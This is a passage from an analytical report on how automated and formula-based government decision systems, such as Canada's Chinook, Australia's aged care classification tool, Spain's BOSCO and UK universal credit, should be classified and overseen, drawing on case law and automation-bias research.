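The draft also comes close to excluding calculations. It suggests that a system might not be making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. The age check resembles that example, but the draft also treats refusing a benefit and determining a tax liability as decisions with legal effects, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) makes clear that simple systems can be covered. A department would therefore be unwise to rely on the payment card example to withhold the safeguards from a 17-year-old. The example fits the hand-written fraud profile even less well. Staff set the profile's points in advance, but the program uses them to evaluate how suspicious a particular claimant is, which is profiling.

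LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, distinguishes two roles for human review in these rules. Review before a decision takes effect can stop the decision from being solely automated. Review after a complaint is one of the safeguards for an automated decision, and doesn't change how the department made it.

If an official is meaningfully involved, the four safeguards don't apply, even when a score strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that part of this gap can be filled by public authorities' older duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need to answer the legal question before them. The House of Lords applied this duty in the *Tameside* case of 1976, when it ruled against a minister who had ordered a council to abandon its plan for selecting grammar school pupils. The minister knew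 that teachers might refuse to cooperate but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. This extension seems sensible but may be hard to enforce, because courts normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made.

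### Do officials follow the advice?

Researchers have found both *automation bias*, in which people follow a computer's advice too readily, and *algorithm aversion*, in which they reject it too readily. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). Participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of how well the teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that human experts had.

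The second and third experiments also tested for *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, for example when it predicts that a teacher from an ethnic minority will perform poorly.

| Experiment | Participants | More likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert? | More likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
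| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The third column shows only that participants didn't defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. They may have deferred too much to both, so the result isn't evidence that officials think for themselves. It makes little difference to the claimant whether an official accepted a wrong score because a computer produced it or because it looked like expert advice.

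The civil servants took part in the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because it relied on a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it, and the effect might fade.

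Evidence from real decisions is more encouraging about reviewers' ability to notice errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare hotline whose staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. The system had shown them some wrongly calculated risk scores, so the researchers could compare each displayed score with the correct one. Staff could also draw on other information about the family, and they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

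A score can also have little effect on decisions. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a risk assessment for some arrested people and not for others before deciding on release. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found in the preliminary data that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This is good evidence that the judge did not defer automatically to the assessment, but weak evidence of how hundreds of staff working to daily targets in a benefits office would behave, because the trial involved only one judge.

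Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) reports an online experiment with 2,140 members of the public, some of whom decided on applications for government home improvement loans. Those who saw a risk assessment became more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. These loans are partly meant to help people who can't easily borrow elsewhere, so predicting default more accurately doesn't by itself lead to better decisions. A reviewer can depart from scores often and still give risk more weight than the programme's designers intended.

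Over-reliance on AI doesn't fall steadily as people learn more about it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The result is a reason to doubt that an hour of introductory training makes someone a competent reviewer, although identifying aircraft is very different from assessing benefit claims.

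A short pilot could also mislead. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to scores as they appear in a larger share of cases. If officials behave like that, a trial that shows scores for one claim in ten will underestimate how much they rely on scores once every claim has one. The model is theoretical, so a department would have to keep measuring reliance after launch to find out whether it applies.

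### Chinook

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using an Excel-based tool called Chinook in 2018. IRCC's *Processing aids* explains that officers handling temporary residence applications had to open several slow screens in the department's main database. Chinook puts the information on one screen. Officers review it and prepare a decision, with reasons if they refuse, and the tool transfers both to the database.

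IRCC has consistently denied that Chinook is a decision-making tool. It says that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and neither makes nor recommends decisions, and that an officer reviews every application. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that the department maintained this position even though one part of Chinook was called the "decision-maker module". The name proves little, since officers could use such a module to record their own decisions.

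The risk indicators are a better reason to doubt the department's account. According to Meurrens on Immigration, a Canadian law blog, IRCC stated in a Federal Court affidavit that officers could create "risk indicators" and "local word flags" to identify applications of concern or priority in the queue. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes keywords as alerting officers to trends or concerns, "not to sort visa applications". An official told members of Parliament in February 2022 that flags were factual and could be positive, for example by showing that someone was coming for a wedding (openparliament.ca, 2022).

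A flag can be factual and still involve judgement. "The applicant mentions a wedding" is a fact, but someone decided that weddings deserve an officer's attention. IRCC emphasises that officers, not Chinook, choose the indicators, which makes them judgements, like DUO's points table.

Outsiders can't easily examine the indicators. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), the department withholds specific keywords connected with investigations and risk profiles because publishing them could help fraudsters. It also doesn't track globally how often officers use the indicators. Case notes show any indicator that appeared on an application, but without overall figures, the department can't readily tell whether officers refuse flagged applicants more often than similar applicants without flags.

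Chinook also displays notes from other automated tools, some of which use advanced analytics. For example, a note on whether an applicant is a minor is a calculation. A note based on a learned model would be a judgement even if Chinook only displayed it, so an auditor has to trace each note to its source.

IRCC reports that Chinook has increased processing volumes by up to 35% in some offices. At that rate, an officer who used to complete 100 applications a week would complete 135, spending about 26% less time on each. If all the saved time had previously been spent waiting for screens to load, the officer would still have as long to think about each application. We can't tell from the figure whether that happened, so it neither proves nor rules out careless review.

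In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), the applicant argued that IRCC had used AI, through Chinook, to help refuse a work permit. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports that Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed a visa officer had made the decision. The judge held that a court must ask whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of whether software contributed to it.

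The ruling settles who decided, but not whether Chinook assists judgement under the directive. It is arguable whether simply displaying information from one database counts as assisting judgement. The indicators fit the directive's test much better, because they direct an officer's attention using criteria that staff developed. IRCC's best argument may be that Chinook was in use before April 2020, but the department has updated it many times and is testing a cloud-based version. Whether those changes are significant enough to bring Chinook under the directive depends on what they altered.

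### Checking what the reviewer does

Organisations can be wrong about whether a human is making their decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many were probably making solely automated decisions, often without realising, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An auditor should therefore look at how officials work, not just at whether the procedure requires a human to decide.

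The simplest thing to check is whether the official has the authority to override the output. An official who doesn't adds no judgement to it, as in Australian aged care, where the law bans overriding the result. Formal permission may also make little difference if overriding requires two pages of reasons and a manager's approval while agreeing takes one click. In 2019 the ICO advised that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

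The auditor can use staffing records to work out how much time an official had for each case. An official who approves 210 refusals in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each. If a typical file takes ten minutes to read, the official can't have read most of them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on decision support.

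Reviewers also need the original evidence, not just the program's interpretation of it. An official who sees only "income discrepancy: high risk" can't tell that the extra 400 on the payroll file was repaid travel expenses. The official needs the payslip, the claimant's explanation and a description of what the system took into account.

The recorded reasons should mention something specific to the case. *Executive Summaries* (2024), by the Canadian law firm BCF, notes that Chinook can generate standardised refusal reasons. Standard wording is acceptable for a refusal on a fixed criterion, but 500 identical paragraphs about a test that requires judgement suggest that nobody weighed the individual facts. Asking for specific reasons may also improve the review. *Computer Says No* (2021) summarises research showing that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly.

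Departure rates are useful but ambiguous. Suppose a program recommends refusing 1,000 claims and officials allow 20 of them, a departure rate of 2%. The program could be accurate and the officials careful, or they could be missing many of its mistakes. To find out which, the auditor draws 100 of the 1,000 at random and gives the files to experienced officials who can't see the recommendation or the original decision. If they would allow 15 and the original officials allowed only two of those, the original officials missed 13 probable mistakes. The experienced officials could be wrong too, so a second group should recheck the disagreements.

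A high departure rate may mean that the program works poorly, as it did with Idaho's budgets. The auditor should also compare rates between groups. If officials dismiss 30% of fraud flags for Dutch-born claimants and 5% for foreign-born claimants with similar files, they may be following the program selectively, which an overall rate would not show.

The ICO warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if officials routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output. The department in the example should therefore provide the safeguards for automated decisions until its officials catch more of the mistakes. Better review could eventually take those decisions outside the UK's special rules, but a program that recommends refusals on an evaluative test would still be automating a judgement.

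## Classifying formulas that the law adopts in place of professional judgement

Lawmakers can replace an evaluative test with a formula. Suppose new regulations for the invented benefit drop the test of whether two people are "living as a couple" and use points instead: 2 for sharing an address for six months, 2 for a joint bank account and 1 for a shared car. Two people with at least 4 points count as a couple. Two friends who share a flat and keep a joint account for the bills score 4, so the department must refuse them, even if every official who reads the file can see that they are only friends.

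A *prescribed formula* is a scoring or classification method set out in legislation or regulations. It is the hardest case for a rule that exempts calculations from oversight. The program only adds up points fixed by law, so it is performing a calculation, but the formula exists to replace a judgement, which is what oversight rules are meant to cover. Since November 2025, Australia has used a formula like this to decide how much care older people receive at home.

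### How the Australian tool sets a budget

Support at Home is a government programme that subsidises nursing, personal care and housework for older people living in their own homes. An assessor meets the applicant and answers the questions in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law say assessors use clinical judgement to complete it, helped where necessary by 11 clinically validated tools, such as tests of memory and mobility. An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding class.

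The criteria are in section 81-10 of the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025). They depend on three things:

- a functional independence score from 0 to 48, which is higher for people who can do more for themselves
- a needs met score from 0 to 36, which is higher for people whose needs are already better covered
- whether the person has "significant compounding factors", which come from questions about cognition and medical conditions, social life, continence, carers, psychological health, and physical health and frailty.

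The Rules, as the minister made them in September 2025, set out every combination. "Basic" in this table means the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, a separate scheme for people who need less help.

| Independence score | Needs met score | Class without significant compounding factors | Class with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | Basic | Basic |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | Basic | Basic |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | Basic | 1 |
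| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

According to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from the care company Mable, annual budgets from November 2025 ranged from A$10,731 in class 1 to A$78,106 in class 8. A person who scores 27 for independence and 25 for needs met, with no significant compounding factors, is in class 4 and receives A$29,696 a year.

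A difference of one point on a 48-point scale can nearly double the budget. Someone with an independence score of 25, a needs met score of 22 and no significant compounding factors is also in class 4. If the assessor's answers had produced an independence score of 24, the same person would be in class 7, with a budget of A$58,148. The table has no provision for borderline cases.

### The equations outside the Rules

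Anyone who knows the two scores can find the right row, but choosing the column is harder. In an internal email from October 2025, an official at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explained that the Rules contain the first two layers of the algorithm but not the third, the regression equations for the compounding factors. The Rules list the relevant questions but don't set how high the scores must be to count as "significant". From class 1 upwards, the difference between the columns is about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

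For residential care, the Rules identify the university study from which the government must derive its method for deciding which factors are significant, but they contain no similar provision for home support. The law therefore defines only part of the calculation, and the department supplies the rest, although this is the best-known example of a calculation said to be fully defined in law.

The department's talking points for assessors call the tool an algorithm "guided by a set of rules", and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it a "rules-based algorithm". That description fits the tool's score bands, but it fits the regression equations less clearly. Such equations normally take their weights from data, as Cnaf's fraud score does, and the department says the algorithm was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. A US federal agency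 with such equations would probably have to treat them as AI under the OMB memorandum. But whether the tool is AI wouldn't affect its status under a rule like Canada's.

The Rules also contain, in section 87-5, a complete formula for setting a person's priority for a place. A person gets 1 point each for living alone, having a cognitive impairment, being an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander person, being homeless or at risk of homelessness, and waiting more than six months in a remote area. Needing urgent access adds 2 points. Five points make a case urgent, 4 high priority, 2 or 3 medium, and fewer standard. A woman with dementia who lives alone has 2 points and medium priority. If the assessor also finds that she needs urgent access, she has 4 points and high priority.

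This looks much like the invented fraud team's points table, except that the points are in the Rules and anyone can check the total. The judgement is whether there is urgent need, and a person makes it.

### What the trial could show

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data independently. Taylor Fry considered whether the data was fit for building a classification system, mainly one that would at first run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. It did not review the model, and its scope excluded whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It advised running any such system for a period before letting it affect funding.

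Assessors used the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of cases, or at most 660 people per scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. Continence, psychological health and cognition all feed into the compounding factors, so there was the least evidence for some of the people whose needs are hardest to assess.

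The department was also still working out how to convert recommended services into money. The trial therefore couldn't show whether A$29,696 buys enough care for a person in class 4, although a sample of 22,002 is large enough to describe how applicants' answers vary.

According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts used the answers on assessment forms to score how much support people would need, and those scores went into the algorithm. The formula therefore reproduces judgements that professionals had already made. The article also argues that each of the 11 tools has an error rate and that these errors compound. Errors in separate tools can partly cancel out when a program combines the scores, so the total isn't necessarily less accurate than the individual scores. The sharp boundaries between classes are a stronger reason for concern, since even a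 small error can move someone from class 7 to class 4. The article's most serious criticism is that no studies show how accurately integrated assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them.

### Assessors lose the power to change the result

An official called an assessment delegate formally decides each person's class, and the law requires the delegate to apply the criteria in the Rules. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department issued a new manual explaining what this requirement meant for assessors. They could still override the algorithm to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move a person from class 3 to class 4 of ongoing home support. The override button remained in the software, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise unexpected overrides with the organisations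 that employ assessors.

According to the talking points, there would be no exception for First Nations people, although assessors should consider culturally appropriate tools. On hardship and other extenuating circumstances, the department replied that the algorithm already accounts for a person's abilities, how well their needs are met and the compounding factors. Anyone unhappy with a classification could request a review within 28 days of the decision notice. Presumably the reviewer must apply the same criteria, and so could correct a wrong answer about whether someone can bathe alone but couldn't award more on the grounds that the formula gives dementia too little weight.

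The department argues that this arrangement makes funding consistent, so that people with similar abilities and needs receive similar amounts whichever assessor they see. Money for aged care is limited, so an assessor who moves one person up a class uses funds that could have helped someone else. If overrides were common, they might also favour applicants with confident relatives who know how to argue.

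These are good reasons to have a formula, but they don't require a ban on exceptions. The formula is also less consistent than it appears. It gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may give different answers about the same person. If assessors are forbidden to change the class, one who thinks the result is too low may be tempted to change an answer instead, which would leave a less honest record than an open override with written reasons.

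### Complaints and the Ombudsman's report

Families, assessors and advocacy groups made hundreds of complaints within six months of the launch, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that requests for review rose nearly sixfold. The increase is a sign of widespread dissatisfaction, but it doesn't show how often people were misclassified, because a new programme with new funding classes would probably have prompted more requests even if it had classified everyone well.

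Individual stories have the same limitation. The campaign petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and went from level 3 of the old four-level system to level 3 of the new eight-level one, with much less support. Finding the cause would require checking whether the assessor's answers were wrong or the formula gave a poor result from correct answers. A review can fix only wrong answers.

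When the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate in April 2026, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) said that flaws in the tool, long waits, higher prices and other features of the programme too often speed up older people's decline.

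The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the main findings:

- The department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.
- The law gives assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate.
- Public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results.
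- The department had not complied with two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations, on transparency and on independent monitoring.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who wrote about the regression equations had said the tool was "not a black box model" and independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because department staff can read the equations but a family that receives only the result can't. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results.

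The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that this work concerned previous versions of the tool, under previous legislation. The Ombudsman's own investigation did not establish whether the results were clinically correct or how often the tool got them wrong, so it supports criticism of how the department runs and explains the system, but not a conclusion about whether the formula is usually right.

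### Proposals to restore an override

The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

According to the petition, the Senate passed a bill to restore human decisions, but the government was blocking it in the House of Representatives. Yesil (2026) writes in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee's interim report has since called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm. This dispute is separate from the general Australian bill on automated decisions.

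SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reported that the government had begun a rapid review of the algorithm by June. The government has since announced an independent review of the classification and priority methods, which it expects to publish in the first half of 2027. It also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. In early December 2026, assessors still had no general power to change a class. How much the new route helps will depend on whether the reviewer can depart from the formula or only check that the assessor applied it properly.

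### The American disability grid

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the US Supreme Court upheld a table that replaced expert evidence. A person qualifies for federal disability benefits only if they can't do their previous work or, given their age, education and experience, any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy. Officials used to rely on vocational experts' testimony about suitable jobs, and claimants in similar positions could get different answers. In 1978 the government issued the medical-vocational guidelines, known as the grid, which give a result for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

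Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, applied for disability benefits because of a back condition and high blood pressure. An administrative law judge found that she could still do light work and used the grid to conclude that she was not disabled. A federal appeals court held that the government had to identify specific jobs she could do, but the Supreme Court reversed. The Court accepted that Congress had required individual decisions, but held that the government could still settle general questions by regulation. The number of light jobs in the United States is the same for every claimant, so judges did not need to decide it again at each hearing.

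Campbell was still entitled to an individual hearing about what she could physically do, and she could argue that the grid did not fit her. The regulations applied the grid only where it accurately described the claimant. The grid was built mainly around strength, so an official could not decide a claim from the grid alone if the person's main problem was depression or poor control of their hands.

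The regulations also forbid officials to apply the grid's age bands mechanically to a claimant who is a few days or months short of the next band. The grid normally classes a claimant with limited schooling and unskilled experience who can do only light work as not disabled at 54 but disabled at 55. Section 81-10 has no similar provision for borderline cases, such as a person who is one point short.

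The ruling supports using a formula for facts that don't vary from person to person. It gives much less support to the Australian tool, because how much help an 84-year-old with dementia needs depends on that person. Justice Marshall, who dissented in part, accepted the grid but thought the judge hadn't asked Campbell enough about what she could do. His objection applies to any prescribed formula, because the accuracy of the result depends on the findings that an official enters.

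### Does legislation settle the judgement?

One view is that a legislated formula settles the judgement democratically. Elected lawmakers have a better claim to decide how to divide a limited budget than hundreds of assessors who each apply their own standards. On this view, class 4 is simply what the law gives to people with certain scores, just as an award of 400 is what the law gives to a claimant with an income of 1,500. Anyone who dislikes the result should therefore try to change the law.

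The opposing view is that legislation only moves the judgement to whoever drafts the formula. Someone chose to end a band at 24, and few lawmakers who read section 81-10 would notice that a one-point difference can shift the result by three classes, so they may approve the numbers without knowing their effect.

The right view depends on the formula. Three questions help to decide: who approved the figures, whether outsiders can reproduce the result, and what happens to a person the formula doesn't fit.

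| | Who approved the figures? | Can outsiders reproduce the result? | Is there an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score bands for home support | The minister, in the Rules | Yes, from the two scores | No |
| Equations for compounding factors | The department, outside the Rules | Unclear, even after the October 2026 publication | No |
| Priority points | The minister, in the Rules | Yes, from the assessor's findings | None in the points table |
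| US disability grid | The responsible federal department, in regulations | Yes, from the findings about the claimant | Yes, where the grid doesn't describe the claimant |

The democratic argument has some force for the score bands and the priority points. It would be stronger if Parliament had debated the figures in a bill. Instead, the minister for aged care, Sam Rae, signed the Rules on 23 September 2025, less than six weeks before they took effect. Parliament can usually reject such rules but can't rewrite them. The Senate's later support for human decisions also makes it hard to argue that elected representatives have settled the matter. The argument fails for the compounding factors because lawmakers never adopted the equations.

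Asking whether a formula has exceptions can mislead someone classifying a system. An exception for unusual cases calls for judgement, so a formula without exceptions looks more like a pure calculation. But if a department lost the exclusion by adding an exception, it would have a reason to keep the formula rigid, which is worse for the people it fits badly. The exception should therefore be classified as a step separate from the formula. An official who decides whether the grid describes a claimant exercises judgement, but that doesn't change how the grid itself is classified.

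### Is the formula an entitlement or an estimate?

If the government moved the regression equations into the Rules and published everything needed to reproduce a result, the system would meet the two conditions drawn from Canada's guide. Its criteria would come from legislation, and anyone could apply them to the assessor's answers without judgement. But the formula would still replace a professional's assessment of the person.

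One test is whether the result could be wrong even if the facts are right and the program follows the law exactly. For the invented benefit, an income of 1,500 produces an award of 400. That award can't be a mistaken estimate, because the formula defines what the claimant is owed, though someone may think it is too little to live on. The points rule for couples can give a wrong result, because it can label two friends a couple. The aged care formula can too. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tells applicants in *Support at Home program* (2025) that they will receive a classification "based on your needs", and a clinician can reasonably say that a particular result understates those needs.

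A prescribed formula that defines an entitlement should be classified as a calculation. A formula that estimates something about a person, such as their needs, abilities or relationship, should stay within the oversight rules even if legislation sets every figure. Publishing the formula lets people check the arithmetic, but only testing can show whether it underestimates the needs of people with dementia. Some lawyers would object that a formula's result is correct by definition once the law adopts it. That is a sound answer to a claim that the decision was unlawful, but oversight rules also exist to find out whether lawful systems treat people badly.

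The actual Australian tool is an easier case than this hypothetical version. The assessor's answers involve human judgement, and looking up the row is a calculation. The department's equations then determine the column using weights that aren't in the law, so a rule like Canada's would cover the system. Before relying on an exclusion, a department with a similar tool should trace every figure to a legal provision, including the points for each answer, because a score band in legislation offers little protection if officials can change the scoring behind it.

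## Testing calculations that fall outside the oversight rules

A system that only calculates can still treat thousands of people wrongly. If its code departs from the law, it repeats the mistake in every similar case. Code that follows the regulations exactly can also produce unlawful results if the regulations themselves are unlawful. An exclusion like Canada's removes the duties to test a system and to publish how well it performs, so the department has to decide for itself how to catch these problems.

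### Spain's electricity discount

A 2009 Spanish law created a discount on electricity bills for an estimated 5 million households, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026). Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018, under stricter rules. Government software called BOSCO checks whether each applicant qualifies.

These rules are well suited to calculation. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) explains in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) that a household qualifies if its income is below a threshold that depends on its size and on listed circumstances such as disability. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify whatever their income. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO checks them against official records, and the company sees a green or red flag that it must follow. A rule like Canada's would probably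 exclude most of this because it applies straightforward criteria from legislation, but in 2024 Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's output as an automated individual decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Civio, a non-profit organisation that monitors public institutions, said that BOSCO departed from the regulation by refusing the discount to widows and by asking large families for consent that the regulation didn't require. The first court to hear the case thought the allegation of errors was unfounded, because the ministry's documents showed how the program worked. The Supreme Court ordered access to the code so that Civio could check it, but didn't find that the program was wrong, so the errors remain allegations.

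A single applicant would struggle to notice either mistake. Someone who gets a red flag receives no reasons, so although they can complain to a consumer service, they have to guess which condition the program marked as failed. The same line of code also refuses everyone else in their position. The court noted that automation multiplies errors in this way. A fault that affected only 1% of 5 million households would affect 50,000, whereas a clerk who misread the same rule would get only their own files wrong.

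### The dispute over BOSCO's source code

In September 2018 Civio asked for the program's specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a description of what the program does and a list of test cases with the expected results. It went to court for the code and lost twice, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favour on 11 September 2025. Civio (2025) calls the ruling precedent-setting.

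The court held that a description of the program was not enough, because only the code shows whether the instructions match the law. If a specification correctly includes a group of pensioners and the code leaves them out, someone who reads only the specification will miss the error. The court also gave weight to the missing reasons and to the lack of an independent authority that supervises such programs. The government had argued that nobody needed the code, because the conditions for the discount are in the law and a rejected applicant can prove that they meet them without showing that the program malfunctioned. That is true, but it only helps people who suspect a mistake and complain.

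The government objected mainly on security and copyright grounds. A ministry IT official warned that attackers could search the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach connected databases, which hold tax records and identify disabled people and victims of gender violence. Spain's national cryptology centre added that releasing source code makes the flaws in any application more serious.

The court accepted that the risk existed, but the risk applies to all software, so if it justified a refusal, nobody could obtain a public body's code. BOSCO's code contains no personal data. Openness can also improve security, because it gives the ministry a reason to write safer code and lets outsiders report flaws early. The court pointed out that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

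This answer is convincing on the law but a little optimistic about the engineering. Outside review improves security only if competent people do it and the ministry fixes what they find. A ministry can reduce the risk by removing passwords and connection details before it releases anything.

On copyright, the court agreed that the state owned the program and could suffer some loss if others copied it. But copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment, which matters much less when a public body writes a program to carry out a legal duty and doesn't compete in a market. The court suggested that the ministry could protect its interest by requiring confidentiality or a signed promise of limited use.

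A separate objection is that preparing code for release takes staff time, because someone has to remove the sensitive parts, explain the rest and answer questions. For a small program with a dozen rules, a department could reasonably publish the rules and some worked examples instead. This work is easier to justify for a program that decides millions of cases without giving reasons. The ruling holds that transparency may sometimes require access to code, and that a court must weigh the interests in each case. It doesn't require the release of all public code.

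### Two wages in one month

Universal credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, shows how a correctly coded calculation can be unlawful. DWP works out each award over a monthly assessment period that starts on the same day of the month as the original claim. The program adds up the wages the claimant received in that period and reduces the award accordingly.

Four working mothers challenged this method in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (Court of Appeal, 2020). Danielle Johnson, who earned £472 a month working in a school canteen, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods began on the last day of a month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. In spring 2018 a claimant with these dates received wages on 28 February and 29 March, because March ended on the Easter weekend. Both payments fell in the assessment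 period that ended on 30 March, and the next period had none.

The same thing could happen to a claimant of the invented benefit who earns 1,500 a month.

| | One wage in each month | Both wages in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| First month's income | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| First month's award | 400 | 0 |
| Second month's income | 1,500 | 0 |
| Second month's award | 400 | 600 |
| Total award | 800 | 600 |

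The claimant earns 3,000 over the two months either way, but loses 200 in benefit when both wages fall in one month. This happens because the formula ignores the first 1,000 of income each month, and a month without wages has no income to ignore. A lower-paid claimant can lose more. Someone who earns 1,200 a month should receive 520 each month, or 1,040 in total. If both wages fall in one month, they receive 40 that month and 600 the next, so they lose 400.

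The universal credit formula ignores a set amount of earnings, called the work allowance. In 2018 the allowance was £192 a month for single parents like Johnson who also received help with housing costs, and DWP reduced the payment by 63% of earnings above it. Each missed allowance therefore cost the claimant about £121. A claimant with Johnson's dates missed four in 2018 and lost about £484, which is close to Johnson's own figure of £500 a year.

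The awards also varied widely. Johnson's ranged from about £480 to over £900, although neither her job nor her family circumstances had changed. Another of the claimants, Claire Woods, once received £64 after a period in which she was paid twice. She put off a planned career in the National Health Service because it also paid staff on the last working day of the month.

### Why the court found the method irrational

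The High Court had ruled that DWP was misreading the regulation, which bases earnings "in respect of" a period on the amounts received in it. Under the High Court's reading, DWP had to adjust the figure when a wage belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because someone would then have to decide which period each payment belonged to, including bonuses for six months' work and lump sums for long jobs. The regulations were meant to let a computer do the calculation without such decisions, so the Court of Appeal held that DWP was right to count whatever arrived in the period.

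The High Court's reading would have required a judgement in the income step, but the Court of Appeal's reading kept the step a calculation, which DWP's program performed correctly.

The court still ruled against DWP. Hall explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages* that the court objected because the regulations provided no other way to calculate earnings when monthly wages arrive early. In English law a decision is irrational if no reasonable authority could have made it, and courts rarely find that a government decision meets this test. Several facts persuaded the court here. The government's lawyer accepted that the effect was arbitrary and served no policy. It recurred several times a year, possibly for 85,000 claimants, and they couldn't avoid it by closing their claims and starting again. It also discouraged work, which universal credit was supposed to encourage.

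The government replied that a large system needs clear rules and that some people will always fall on the wrong side of them. The court agreed in general and gave a minimum age of 18 as an example of a rule that can be reasonable despite hard cases. But the purpose of an age limit explains why it treats a 17-year-old differently, whereas nothing explained why Johnson should receive less than someone with the same job who had claimed mid-month.

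Cost was the government's other main argument. One DWP official estimated that a software change would cost at least £7.35 million, and another estimated that a more extensive rebuild would cost many hundreds of millions. Even the lower estimate is uncertain, but it works out at about £86 for each of 85,000 claimants, which is less than Johnson lost from one missed allowance. Correcting a claim by hand would take about an hour and a half. The court didn't accept that programmers couldn't make the computer recognise a wage that had arrived early, because weekend paydays can be predicted years ahead.

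Meers's *Fatally upsetting the computer* describes the problem as an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design. That fairly describes how the scheme came about, but the regulations required the same result, so a tester who compared the code with the regulations would have reported no errors.

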